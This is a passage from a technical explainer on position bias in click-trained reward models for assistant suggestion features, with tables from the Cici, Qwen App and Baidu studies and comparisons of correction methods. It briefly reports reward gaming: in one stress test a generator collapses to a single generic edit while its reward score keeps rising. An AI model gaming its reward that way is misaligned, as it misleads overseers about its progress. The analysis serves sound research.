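Each model does well on the kind of data it was trained on. A developer who switched from raw to filtered pairs for both training and testing would see accuracy rise from 69% to 80%, even though users have no preference that either model could learn. Only the last column shows this.

Gilotte used Criteo's shuffled banners for a test of this kind on ads. Neither the Cici team nor the Qwen App team reports testing its reward models on deliberately shuffled lists.

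### Agreement with experts

Expert scores partly avoid the problem because they don't come from taps. At Qwen App, experts rated suggestions as excellent (3), usable (2), unusable (1) or a severe failure (0), such as a suggestion to remove a hat from a picture that has no hat.

Zhang and colleagues compared three reward models against these ratings, using pairs of suggestions for the same request. "Agreement" in the table covers only pairs whose ratings differ by at least two points. The next column gives the average percentile the model assigned to good suggestions (rated 2 or 3) minus the average for bad ones (rated 0 or 1), on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far the model ranked severe failures above merely unusable suggestions, though a good model wouldn't rank them higher.

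| Reward model | Training pairs | Agreement with experts | Good above bad | Severe failures above unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pairs, 2B | 125,000 | 49.0% | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Filtered pairs, 2B | 160,000 | 51.5% | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Filtered pairs, 8B | 160,000 | 56.9% | 0.086 | 0.041 |

Results were better with the filter on all three measures, but agreement improved only slightly. The comparison used at most 2,199 pairs, so each agreement figure has a margin of error of at least two points. Neither of the 2B models is clearly better than guessing.

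The filtered model also had 28% more training pairs, which might account for some of its advantage. The filter only deletes pairs, so a full set of raw pairs from the same log should be larger than the filtered set. The two training sets therefore probably differ in some other way too. Each row also comes from one independently trained model, and retraining the same model can give a slightly different result.

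Increasing the model from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised agreement by 5.4 points, about twice the gain from filtering the pairs. But the larger model did not change the ranking of severe failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the labels. The model receives the image, but the clicks it learns from show which edits people found appealing, not which ones are possible.

Experts and users also want somewhat different things, so even a perfect model of users' taps wouldn't agree with the experts every time. The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the filter failed to remove position bias.

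### Accuracy at Cici

Yin and colleagues trained all their reward models on filtered pairs, 950,000 in total, so their results can't show what the filter changed. They measured how well such models predict later clicks by testing four models on pairs from the same period as the training data, on pairs from each of the next four weeks, and on week-four pairs from a newly trained generator.

| Reward model | Same period | Week 4 | Week 4, new generator |
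| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 66.8% | 67.5% | 58.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, 32B | 67.3% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| Mean and spread, 8B | 67.0% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Both suggestions read together, 8B | 69.5% | 66.1% | 56.3% |

An accuracy of 67% may be better than it looks. If the typical true gap between two suggestions were 0.7, users would choose the better one only 67% of the time, and no model could predict their choices more accurately. Some of that accuracy could also come from patterns in the order of suggestions, as in the example of short and long questions.

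Time alone did little harm to the first three models, but all four lost between 8 and 10 points when the generator changed. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the new generator writing suggestions unlike those in the training data. Their mean-and-spread model's average confidence score was also lower on these pairs, at 0.224 instead of 0.331. But this score grows with the gap between two suggestions, so it would also fall if the new suggestions were closer in quality.

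The filter could have caused part of the drop. The new generator may have learned to write the highest-scoring suggestion first, as described earlier. The winner of a filtered test pair would then usually be the suggestion with the lower score. If the generator always followed the reward model's ranking, the reward model would be 0% accurate on filtered pairs, whatever users preferred.

So if the team filtered its test pairs the same way as its training pairs, the 58.6% accuracy may understate how well the reward model works on the new suggestions. Reporting accuracy separately for raw and filtered pairs would help show how much of the drop comes from the selection of pairs.

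### Where the online gains came from

In a live test, the final version of Cici's generator had a 34.03% higher click-through rate than a version that relied only on a prompt. Each version received 5% of traffic for seven days. The click-through rate counts a tap on any of the three suggestions, so a generator can't improve it by moving taps from one position to another. This makes the live test a fairer measure than accuracy on logged pairs.

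Most of the rise in click-through came before the reward model was used to train the generator. Fine-tuning on data derived from clicked suggestions raised click-through by 24.73%, and Yin and colleagues describe no position filter for that stage. Reinforcement learning brought the total rise to 34.03%, which put click-through 7.5% above the fine-tuned version's.

Several rewards also contributed to that 7.5%. Besides the click-based reward model, the team used a general-purpose reward model and separate rewards for qualities including diversity, length and format. Experts rated 100 conversations, giving one point for each useful suggestion, and the generator's lead over the prompted version fell from 80 points to 44 when the team removed the click-based model. That model therefore seems to have mattered, but the team didn't compare it with one trained on raw pairs, and none of the 34% can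 be credited to the filter.

Other choices about data had a larger measured effect than the whole reinforcement learning stage. In its simplest fine-tuning method, the team kept all three suggestions whenever a user had tapped one of them, and click-through rose by only 11.27%. To get the 24.73% increase, the team first trained a larger model on only the tapped suggestions, then used it to write better training examples. This raised click-through by 12% over the simplest method.

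The Qwen App results were similar. Fine-tuning on examples based on the reviewed table of edits raised click-through by 25.33% over a prompted version. Adding click-based training brought the gain to 33.48% over the prompted version, or 6.5% over the fine-tuned one. This test also compared whole generators and didn't include one trained on raw pairs.

To measure the filter's effect online, a team would have to train two generators that differ only in whether the reward model's pairs were filtered, then show each one's output to a randomly chosen group of users. Both companies already run such live tests, so the main extra work would be a second round of training.

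### More taps but fewer images kept

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often users kept the edited image and how many turns they took in a conversation. The test ran for 14 days, with millions of users for each version. The online changes below are relative to the prompted version. The last column gives the share of suggestions that referred to something that wasn't in the image or asked for a change that was already in place.

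| Version | Click-through | Images kept | Turns per user | Suggestions that don't fit the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | – | – | – | 8.6% |
| Fine-tuned | +25.33% | +13.70% | +33.64% | 3.0% |
| Click-based training added | +33.48% | +7.50% | +32.56% | 3.7% |
| Image check added | +32.70% | +16.32% | +39.90% | 0.9% |

Compared with the fine-tuned version, click-based training increased taps by 6.5% but reduced the rate at which users kept images by 5.5%. The paper reports statistical significance only for comparisons with the prompted version, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance with this many users. If the team calculated the rate per image, part of the fall could be harmless, because people who try more edits may keep a smaller share of them.

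The filter can't prevent this kind of failure, because even a reward model that learned users' taps with no position bias would still favor suggestions that look appealing before anyone has seen the result. In the team's offline tests, the first round of click-based training raised the experts' total score over 800 suggestions from 332 to 374 points above the prompted version, but it also raised the share of redundant suggestions from 17.2% to 28.1%. The version that went online had extra safeguards, which brought redundancy down to 11.9%.

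Adding the image check reversed the fall in images kept and reduced taps very little, but it's less clear why. Click-based training had increased the share of suggestions that didn't fit the image by only 0.7 percentage points, which seems too little to cause a 5.5% fall unless users were especially likely to tap those suggestions. The check may also have made the generator's edits more useful in other ways, since the experts' scores rose too.

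### Preferences that survived the filter

The reward models at both companies still strongly favored particular kinds of wording. At Cici, suggestions scored higher when they began with verbs such as "Make", "Use", "Add" or "Provide". Yin and colleagues deleted single words to test how much the scores depended on them. "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34. Without "Make", it was no longer a sentence, but it still scored 2.56, well above the 1.88 for "Revise it to be more specific to a particular type of computer."

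Generic suggestions also scored well. "Make it more engaging" scored 2.51 after a request for ten questions about computers, 1.44 after a request to define honesty for first-graders and 1.14 after a request for an oath in Tagalog. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats such phrases as helpful everywhere, but positive scores alone don't establish that, because only score differences between suggestions for the same conversation are meaningful in a Bradley–Terry model. In the computer conversation, "Make it more engaging" scored below the best specific suggestion but far above "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?", which scored 0.14.

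Many users may prefer short commands, as Yin and colleagues think, but the filter could also have contributed to this result. If Cici's generator tended to put a generic command last, after two more specific questions, such commands would win more of the filtered pairs than users' preferences alone would produce. The team could check this by counting how often each kind of suggestion appeared in each position.

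At Qwen App, the reward model scored the padded wording higher in all ten test pairs, which would happen about 1 time in 1,000 if either wording were equally likely to score higher. Because the test is small, it shows the direction of the bias better than its size. The generator's suggestions grew to 17 characters, which shows that the bias was strong enough to affect training.

In the Qwen App stress test, the generator collapsed to one generic edit, yet the click model's average score rose by 2.46 over 160 training steps, which would normally look like progress. By then, the team's measure of reuse across images had reached 99.9%, but repetition within each list was only 0.1%, so checking one list at a time would have missed the problem.

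This collapse can happen without position bias. If one generic edit scores slightly higher than the alternatives for almost every image, training a generator only on that score pushes it to write that edit every time. The team's additional rewards prevented this in the deployed version, where reuse across images was 54.3%, slightly below the fine-tuned version's 57.3%.

### Other systems trained on clicks

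Developers also use click models in online shopping. *EAGER* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba International that suggests searches after a shopper clicks on a product. The team fine-tuned a language model on click logs to estimate whether a shopper would click a given search.

In a nine-day live test, adding the new suggestions to the existing system raised two measures of click-through by 0.83% and 1.28%, and the number of payments by 3.49%. As at Cici, the test measured the whole system. Yuan and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning stage, which uses the click model as one of its rewards. The share of cases in which at least one suggestion matched what the shopper went on to click fell only from 93.82% to 93.76%. They conclude that this stage mainly helped the generator follow business rules. The click model also ranked examples for fine-tuning,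 so this comparison doesn't measure its full contribution.

Baidu's developers keep all the clicks and give their click model the position of each suggestion. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding position using AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked suggestion higher than a random unclicked one. Adding position raised one model's AUC from 0.7499 to 0.7561 for lists of three follow-up questions, and from 0.7678 to 0.7736 for the longer lists of writing suggestions.

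The improvement in AUC shows that position helps to predict clicks. Min and colleagues present it as evidence that debiasing is important, but the test clicks contain the same position bias as the training clicks, so a model can improve its AUC by predicting that bias more accurately. The improvement doesn't show whether the part of the score that depends on content has become fairer.

The Baidu model also gave higher scores to longer suggestions, even though its developers had not filtered clicks by position. This makes it less likely that the skip-above rule alone caused the length preference at Qwen App. Baidu's developers dealt with their model's preference by choosing preferred and rejected lists of similar length when they trained the generator.

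They also compared two ways of training the generator. The first used clicked and unclicked examples directly, and the second used the click model's predictions to choose which lists the generator should prefer. With Direct Preference Optimization and three follow-up questions, the first method lowered the estimated click-through rate by 0.49%, while the second raised it by 103.57%. In their other paper, on the same assistant, Min and colleagues report a fall of 1.42% and a rise of 60.15% for the same comparison.

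These results are a warning against training directly on raw clicks, but they don't measure the harm from position bias, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The click model's predictions combine evidence from many users, so they are less noisy than individual clicks. The second method also compares the best and worst of several new lists, which gives the generator much clearer examples of what to do and what to avoid.

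The estimated gains were too high as well. After several rounds of training, the click model predicted improvements of 120%, 56% and 78% on Baidu's three tasks, but the average gains in a seven-day live test were 63%, 24% and 42%. The researchers explain that a model trained on clicks from the original generator is less accurate on suggestions with much higher click rates. Repeatedly choosing lists with high predictions also favors lists that the model overrates.

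Higher scores may bring no detectable gain. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test in which one training method improved some offline reward measures, but its effects on the main engagement measures were small and not statistically significant.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that some position bias may remain in their system despite the position input. Their click model lost accuracy when they removed that input, but they don't report a test on shuffled lists that would show how much bias was left.

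## Correcting for position without discarding clicks

Baidu's click model keeps every click and takes position as an input. Some other methods that keep all the data add a position term to the predicted win rate, while others give more weight to clicks on positions that users rarely look at. All of these methods need a reliable estimate of the position effect, which can be hard to get from an ordinary click log.

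### Adding the offset to the loss

The usual loss has no term for position, but a developer can add one:

−log sigmoid(r_w − r_l + b_pos(w) − b_pos(l)),

where w is the winner, l is the loser and b_k is the offset of position k. The offsets play a part only in training. When the reward model scores a new suggestion, it returns r alone.

Statisticians have long used a term like this for comparisons in which order matters, such as taste tests where the first sample has an advantage. Davidson and Beaver added one to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Their order effect multiplies the strength of one item in the pair, which is the same as adding a constant to the gap between the scores.

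In the two-question example, the true gap is 1 and the offset difference is 1.5. When B comes first, it wins 92% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.5. The new loss attributes 1.5 of that to position, leaving 1. When B comes second, it wins 38% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −0.5, and adding back 1.5 gives 1. So the learned gap is 1 no matter how often B comes first, even if the order never changes.

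The method also needs less data. When the order is random, it needs about 26 displays to reach a result two standard errors from no preference, compared with about 44 for raw pairs and 40 for the filter.

These results assume that the developer knows the offset. If she enters 1.0 instead of 1.5, the learned gap is 0.5 when B always comes second and 1.5 when B always comes first. With random order, the two errors partly cancel, and the learned gap is 0.78.

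A single offset per position can also be too simple. If users stop at the first good suggestion, an offset of 0.5 would be right for a suggestion with an appeal of 0.4 but would underrate one with an appeal of 0.1 by about 0.4.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) reports that YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have used a related design, the two-tower model. One network scores the content and another scores the position, sometimes with details such as device type. The model adds the two scores and applies the sigmoid function to predict whether the user clicks the item. The company then ranks items by the content score alone.

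### Giving more weight to clicks on rarely seen positions

Inverse propensity weighting changes how much each click counts without changing the model. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel developed it for training search rankings. The paper was partly a response to the reversal problem in the preferences Joachims drew from skipped links in 2002.

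The propensity of a position is the chance that a user examines it, θ_k. In the position-based model, the click rate is θ_k × γ, so dividing each click by θ_k leaves the item's appeal, γ:

average of (click / θ_k) = (θ_k × γ) / θ_k = γ.

With the examination rates from the monstera example (100%, 70% and 42%), a click counts as 1 in first place, 1.43 in second and 2.38 in third. Multiplying the click rates of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.13 by these weights recovers the true appeals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

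Joachims and his co-authors wanted to estimate the sum of the ranks that a new ranking gives to relevant results. Their estimate uses only clicked results, so they don't have to decide what a missing click means. The method also doesn't need the same query to come up repeatedly, so it would suit an assistant. But users must have some chance of examining every position where a relevant item might appear, because no weight can make up for clicks that never happen. The researchers report that the method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

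Weighting also works in the two-question example, where each user taps exactly one suggestion. The propensity of position k is then proportional to e^(b_k), and weighting each tap by e^(−b_k) gives the true gap of 1 in either order.

### The price in noise

Suppose a suggestion has an appeal of 0.3, and the app shows it 1,000 times in a position that users examine 90% of the time. It gets about 270 clicks, each counting as 1.11. In a position that users examine 10% of the time, it gets about 30 clicks, each counting as 10. Both estimates of its appeal are right on average, but chance typically moves the estimate by 0.016 in the better position and 0.054 in the worse one. The developer would need about 12 times as many displays in the worse position to get the same precision.

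A common remedy is clipping, which limits the largest weight by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.2, each click in the worse position counts as 5 clicks instead of 10. This halves the noise, but it also halves the estimated appeal, from 0.30 to 0.15. Clipping makes the estimate more accurate on average only if the app shows this suggestion fewer than about 100 times.

Oosterhuis describes variance as an obstacle to using the method in real products. His doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of what users prefer and corrects it with the weighted clicks. In simulations with five-item rankings, the estimator needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what ordinary weighting achieved with a billion.

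Three suggestions on one screen probably have propensities much closer together than 0.9 and 0.1, so variance should be a smaller problem for an assistant than for a search page. Variance could still matter if the third suggestion is off the edge of the screen.

### When users trust the top position

Dividing clicks by a propensity fails if users click poor items just because they are at the top. With the trust-bias values Oosterhuis used in simulation, an irrelevant item is clicked 65% of the time when ranked first. Dividing 0.65 by any propensity still gives a positive number, so the item looks relevant.

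The affine correction subtracts these unearned clicks before dividing. In the trust-bias model, the click rate is α_k × γ + β_k, so

average of (click − β_k) / α_k = γ.

With A first and B second, the unrounded click rates were 0.755 for A and 0.472 for B. The correction recovers their true relevances, (0.755 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.3 for A and (0.472 − 0.26) / 0.53 = 0.4 for B. Oosterhuis credits this extension to Vardasbi and colleagues.

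The correction uses two numbers for each position instead of one, and it counts missing clicks as well as clicks. In first place, a click counts as (1 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 1, and a missing click counts as (0 − 0.65) / 0.35 ≈ −1.86. Users click almost anything in that position, so a missing click is stronger evidence than a click.

### Weighting the loser as well

Inverse propensity weighting corrects only the winner of each pair. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the loser may be a relevant item the user never saw. The paper shows that comparing two relevant items pushes their scores together and distorts the ranking. In a test with 128,000 simulated clicks, including such pairs made the rankings clearly worse.

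Their remedy, propensity ratio scoring, multiplies the loss for each pair by

θ_pos(l) / θ_pos(w).

The numerator reduces the weight of a loser that the user probably didn't see. Ideally, it would be the chance that the user saw the item given that they didn't click it, but that chance depends on the item's relevance, so the method approximates it with the propensity of the item's position.

The table compares this with the skip-above rule on the monstera list, which has soil (A) on top, then watering (B), then rot (C).

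| Pair | Weight under the skip-above rule | Weight under propensity ratio scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 0 | 0.70 |
| A beats C | 0 | 0.42 |
| B beats A | 1 | 1.43 |
| B beats C | 0 | 0.60 |
| C beats A | 1 | 2.38 |
| C beats B | 1 | 1.67 |

Like the filter, propensity ratio scoring favors pairs that oppose the displayed order, but it keeps the others. It can therefore overcorrect in the same direction. For example, if two suggestions each have an appeal of 0.3 and users examine their positions 100% and 70% of the time, the top suggestion should win 50% of the pairs. Under the position-based model, it wins 62% of the raw pairs, 53% after inverse propensity weighting and 44% after propensity ratio scoring.

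The theory behind the method treats each item as either relevant or irrelevant, so only one of two items can rightly win. If users' tastes differ, both can win, and the ratio gives more weight to the lower item's wins. The problem is worse when users tap exactly one suggestion. In the two-question example, weighting the winner already recovers the true gap of 1. Adding the loser's weight would change the gap to −0.5 if B always came first.

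### How developers estimate propensities

The most direct way to estimate propensities is to move items at random. Joachims and colleagues ran a small pilot experiment that randomly swapped lower results into the top position. Random swaps give the two positions equally good items on average, so any difference in click rates comes from position. If users click 30% of the items in first place and 12% of those in fourth, the propensity of fourth place is 0.4 times that of first. The ratio is enough, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which items score higher.

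An assistant could measure position bias with a fairly small experiment. If equally appealing suggestions in first, second and third place get 50%, 30% and 20% of the taps, about 2,800 taps on shuffled lists would be enough to estimate the offset between first and third place with a standard error of 0.05. The Qwen App team started with over 200 times as many taps.

Some developers use past changes in position, a method known as intervention harvesting. If a company has tested two ranking systems, the same result may have appeared second under one and fourth under the other. Comparing its click rates in the two positions gives the ratio without a new experiment. This works for search, but an assistant's suggestions rarely repeat, apart from stock phrases and fixed templates.

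Another option is to learn propensities and relevance together. Regression-EM, from the 2018 Google paper on email and file search, starts with a guess at both. Suppose it gives an unclicked item a 40% chance of being relevant and a 70% chance that the user examined it. The chance that the item is relevant despite the missing click is then

0.4 × (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.17.

The program uses 0.17 as the item's training label, makes a similar calculation for examination, retrains both models and repeats. This method needs no experiment, but an error in one model can carry over into the other.

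### When the order never changes

Learning the offset from the same clicks requires the order to vary. If B comes first for some users and second for others, the log contains two win rates, which correspond to gaps of 2.5 and −0.5. Their average is the true gap, 1, and half their difference is the offset difference, 1.5.

If B always comes second, the log contains only the combined difference of −0.5. A true gap of 1 with an offset difference of 1.5, a gap of 0 with an offset difference of 0.5, and a gap of −0.5 with no position bias all fit it equally well. Collecting more taps wouldn't show which is correct.

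Oosterhuis described this limit in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022). As Hager and colleagues summarise it, if items don't change places, infinitely many combinations of relevance and position bias can explain the clicks equally well. Their 2025 paper sets out how much variation is enough. Two positions are linked if the same item has appeared in both. If these links connect all the positions, directly or through others, the clicks determine every score and offset, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

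They also prove that similar items can take the place of identical ones, as long as the scoring model can't give very different scores to nearly identical items. This matters for assistants because two suggestions about watering may be worded differently but still be similar enough to compare. But if an app always puts refresh-like options last, and nothing similar ever appears higher up, we can't tell from the log whether users dislike those options or just the last position.

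To test the theory, researchers simulated a million search sessions using data from Bing. They gave the simulated users a known position bias and ranked the results in a fixed order. Models that scored each result from its features recovered the bias correctly, but a model with a separate score for each result did not.

The feature-based models had an advantage because their form matched the way the researchers had generated the users' preferences. In other simulations, the researchers gave a model too simple a formula or hid 36 of the 136 features that the logging policy had used. The estimates were then wrong, and they got worse as the order became less random. Weighting each item by how rarely it appeared in its position removed only the part of the error due to the logging policy, and this weighting didn't help when the order was completely fixed.

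Islam and colleagues are more pessimistic about adding position to a model, arguing that it gives biased estimates because the old system chose the positions using the same features. Hager and colleagues show that this overlap causes no bias if the model has the right form and the positions vary enough. The two papers disagree less in practice, because no reward model has exactly the right form and a generator may order its suggestions using information that the reward model lacks.

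Islam and colleagues propose to predict each item's old position from its features and use the difference between the actual and predicted positions. They acknowledge that this isn't enough alone, because the difference adds no independent variation in position. They therefore rely on the old ranking being noisier for some kinds of items, such as new ones with little history, than for others. A developer who can shuffle three suggestions has a simpler source of variation.

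For a reward model that reads text, accuracy also conflicts with separability. A larger model can represent preferences better, but it can also pick up small differences in wording that reveal the position. Hager and colleagues suggest using smaller networks or fewer features if no randomised data is available, but warn that a model that is too simple will represent preferences inaccurately.

### Learning from clicks and copies

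ImplicitRM, the method in Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on implicit feedback, was designed for reward models from the start. It deals with users who like an output but don't act on it. Each output belongs to one of four groups, and only one of these groups can be identified from the log.

| Group | User likes the output | User is disposed to act | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
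| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Click or copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

One small network estimates the chance y that the user likes the output, and another estimates the chance t that the user is disposed to act. For an output with no click, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

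q = y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t),

leaving out a small constant that the researchers add for stability. For a clicked output, q is 1. The preference network then trains on the loss

−[q × log y + (1 − q) × log(1 − y)],

with q held fixed during each step. The second network trains in the same way on the chance that the user was disposed to act.

The formula for q is the same as in Regression-EM, with the chance of acting in place of the chance of examination. But Regression-EM estimates examination from position, whereas both networks in ImplicitRM take the same prompt and response as input. If an output gets a click 20% of the time, it could be that 20% of users like it and always act on it, or that everyone likes it but only 20% act on it. The researchers prove that their loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but clicks alone don't guarantee that they are.

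The experiments used three public data sets with explicit labels for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. The researchers hid some positive labels to imitate missing clicks, then tested each model on the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that a model explains.

| Data set | Missing clicks treated as dislikes | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
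| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though another method had a smaller average error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. When the researchers stopped the second network from learning, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating missing clicks as dislikes was larger when more clicks were missing. On UltraFeedback, the advantage was about 0.65 when 10% of liked outputs had a click and 0.10 when 90% did.

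The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. One, with 7 billion parameters, gave safe responses to 92.6% of the prompts in a standard test when it trained on ImplicitRM's scores, and to 83.8% when it trained on the simplest reward model's scores. Another language model judged the responses.

As the researchers describe the simulation, every liked output has the same chance of getting a click. This makes it easier than real use in one respect, because it leaves out the uneven copying that motivated ImplicitRM.

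ImplicitRM doesn't model display position. Its input is a single prompt and response, with no competing items. A developer could add position as an input to the network that estimates t, giving that network information the preference network doesn't have. It would still need data with varied display orders to separate the effect of position from that of content, and Wang and colleagues didn't test this version.

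### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated users who behave as the corrections assume. Baidu has released a log of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions, with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. The data set's creators tested four standard corrections and found that they did no better overall than ignoring position bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected a problem with those experiments, partly because a random ranking scored higher than all the trained models.

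They cleaned a sample of the data, built better text features and retrained the models on about 1.8 million sessions. The position bias was strong, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results. The table shows how well the models predicted clicks and how well they ranked results, as judged by the experts. The ranking score adds up the value of the top ten results, with more weight on higher positions.

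| Training method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Expert-judged ranking (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One item at a time, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| One item at a time, two-tower | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| One item at a time, Regression-EM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| One item at a time, inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Whole list, no correction | – | 7.84 |
| Whole list, inverse propensity weighting | – | 7.89 |
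| Comparisons within the list, no correction | – | 8.23 |
| Random order | – | 6.69 |

All three corrections improved click predictions. But the two-tower model and Regression-EM didn't produce a statistically significant improvement in the ranking, and inverse propensity weighting made it significantly worse. Comparing the results in a list with one another helped far more than any correction for position.

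Even the best of these models ranked results worse than BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, which scored 9.54. Some of the models took BM25 scores as inputs, yet after training on clicks they still ranked results worse than BM25 alone.

The corrections had larger effects, both good and bad, when the researchers trained whole language models on clicks. The two-tower method raised the ranking score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30, worse than a random order. The best language model learned from whole lists with no correction and scored 8.48, but adding the weighting reduced its score to 7.45. Because training took so many resources, the researchers didn't tune these models individually, so the exact differences may change in another run.

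Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Real users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The experts also rated many results from far below the top ten, which were absent from the models' training data. Baidu's existing ranking may have been hard to improve on. Experts and users may also want different things, as the ratings at Qwen App suggested.

They think the log probably had enough variation in position, because the four estimates of position bias agreed. But they note that results probably changed position because Baidu's system used information missing from the data, rather than by chance, so all four estimates could share the same error.

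These tests don't show that correcting for position is useless for a reward model, because expert ratings of web pages only indirectly measure what users would tap in a fair display. The tests do confirm that better click prediction, which Min and colleagues reported for Baidu's assistant, isn't evidence of a successful correction.

### The methods compared

A team can combine several of these methods. It could shuffle the suggestions for a small share of users, estimate the offsets from their taps, use those offsets in the loss for all the data, and keep some of the shuffled lists for testing. The table compares the methods separately.

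| Method | Data kept | What has to be true | Variance | Cost to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pairs | All taps | Position has no effect, or order is unrelated to content | Low, but a fixed order gives a precise wrong answer | None |
| Skip-above rule | Only taps below first place, about 56% of records at Qwen App | Users reject the items they pass over, and order is unrelated to content | Similar to raw pairs in the two-question example, despite fewer taps | None |
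| Inverse propensity weighting | All taps | Examination depends only on position, the propensities are accurate, and users don't click poor items because they are on top | High if users rarely examine some positions | None, or a small experiment to estimate propensities |
| Offset in the loss | All taps | Each position adds a fixed amount to appeal, and the developer knows that amount or similar items appear in several positions | Lowest in the two-question example if the offset is known; high if content nearly determines position | None, or a small experiment to estimate offsets |
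| Randomised display | All taps on shuffled lists | Users who tap by position want the same things as other users | Moderate, because position bias becomes noise | Some users see the best suggestion lower down |
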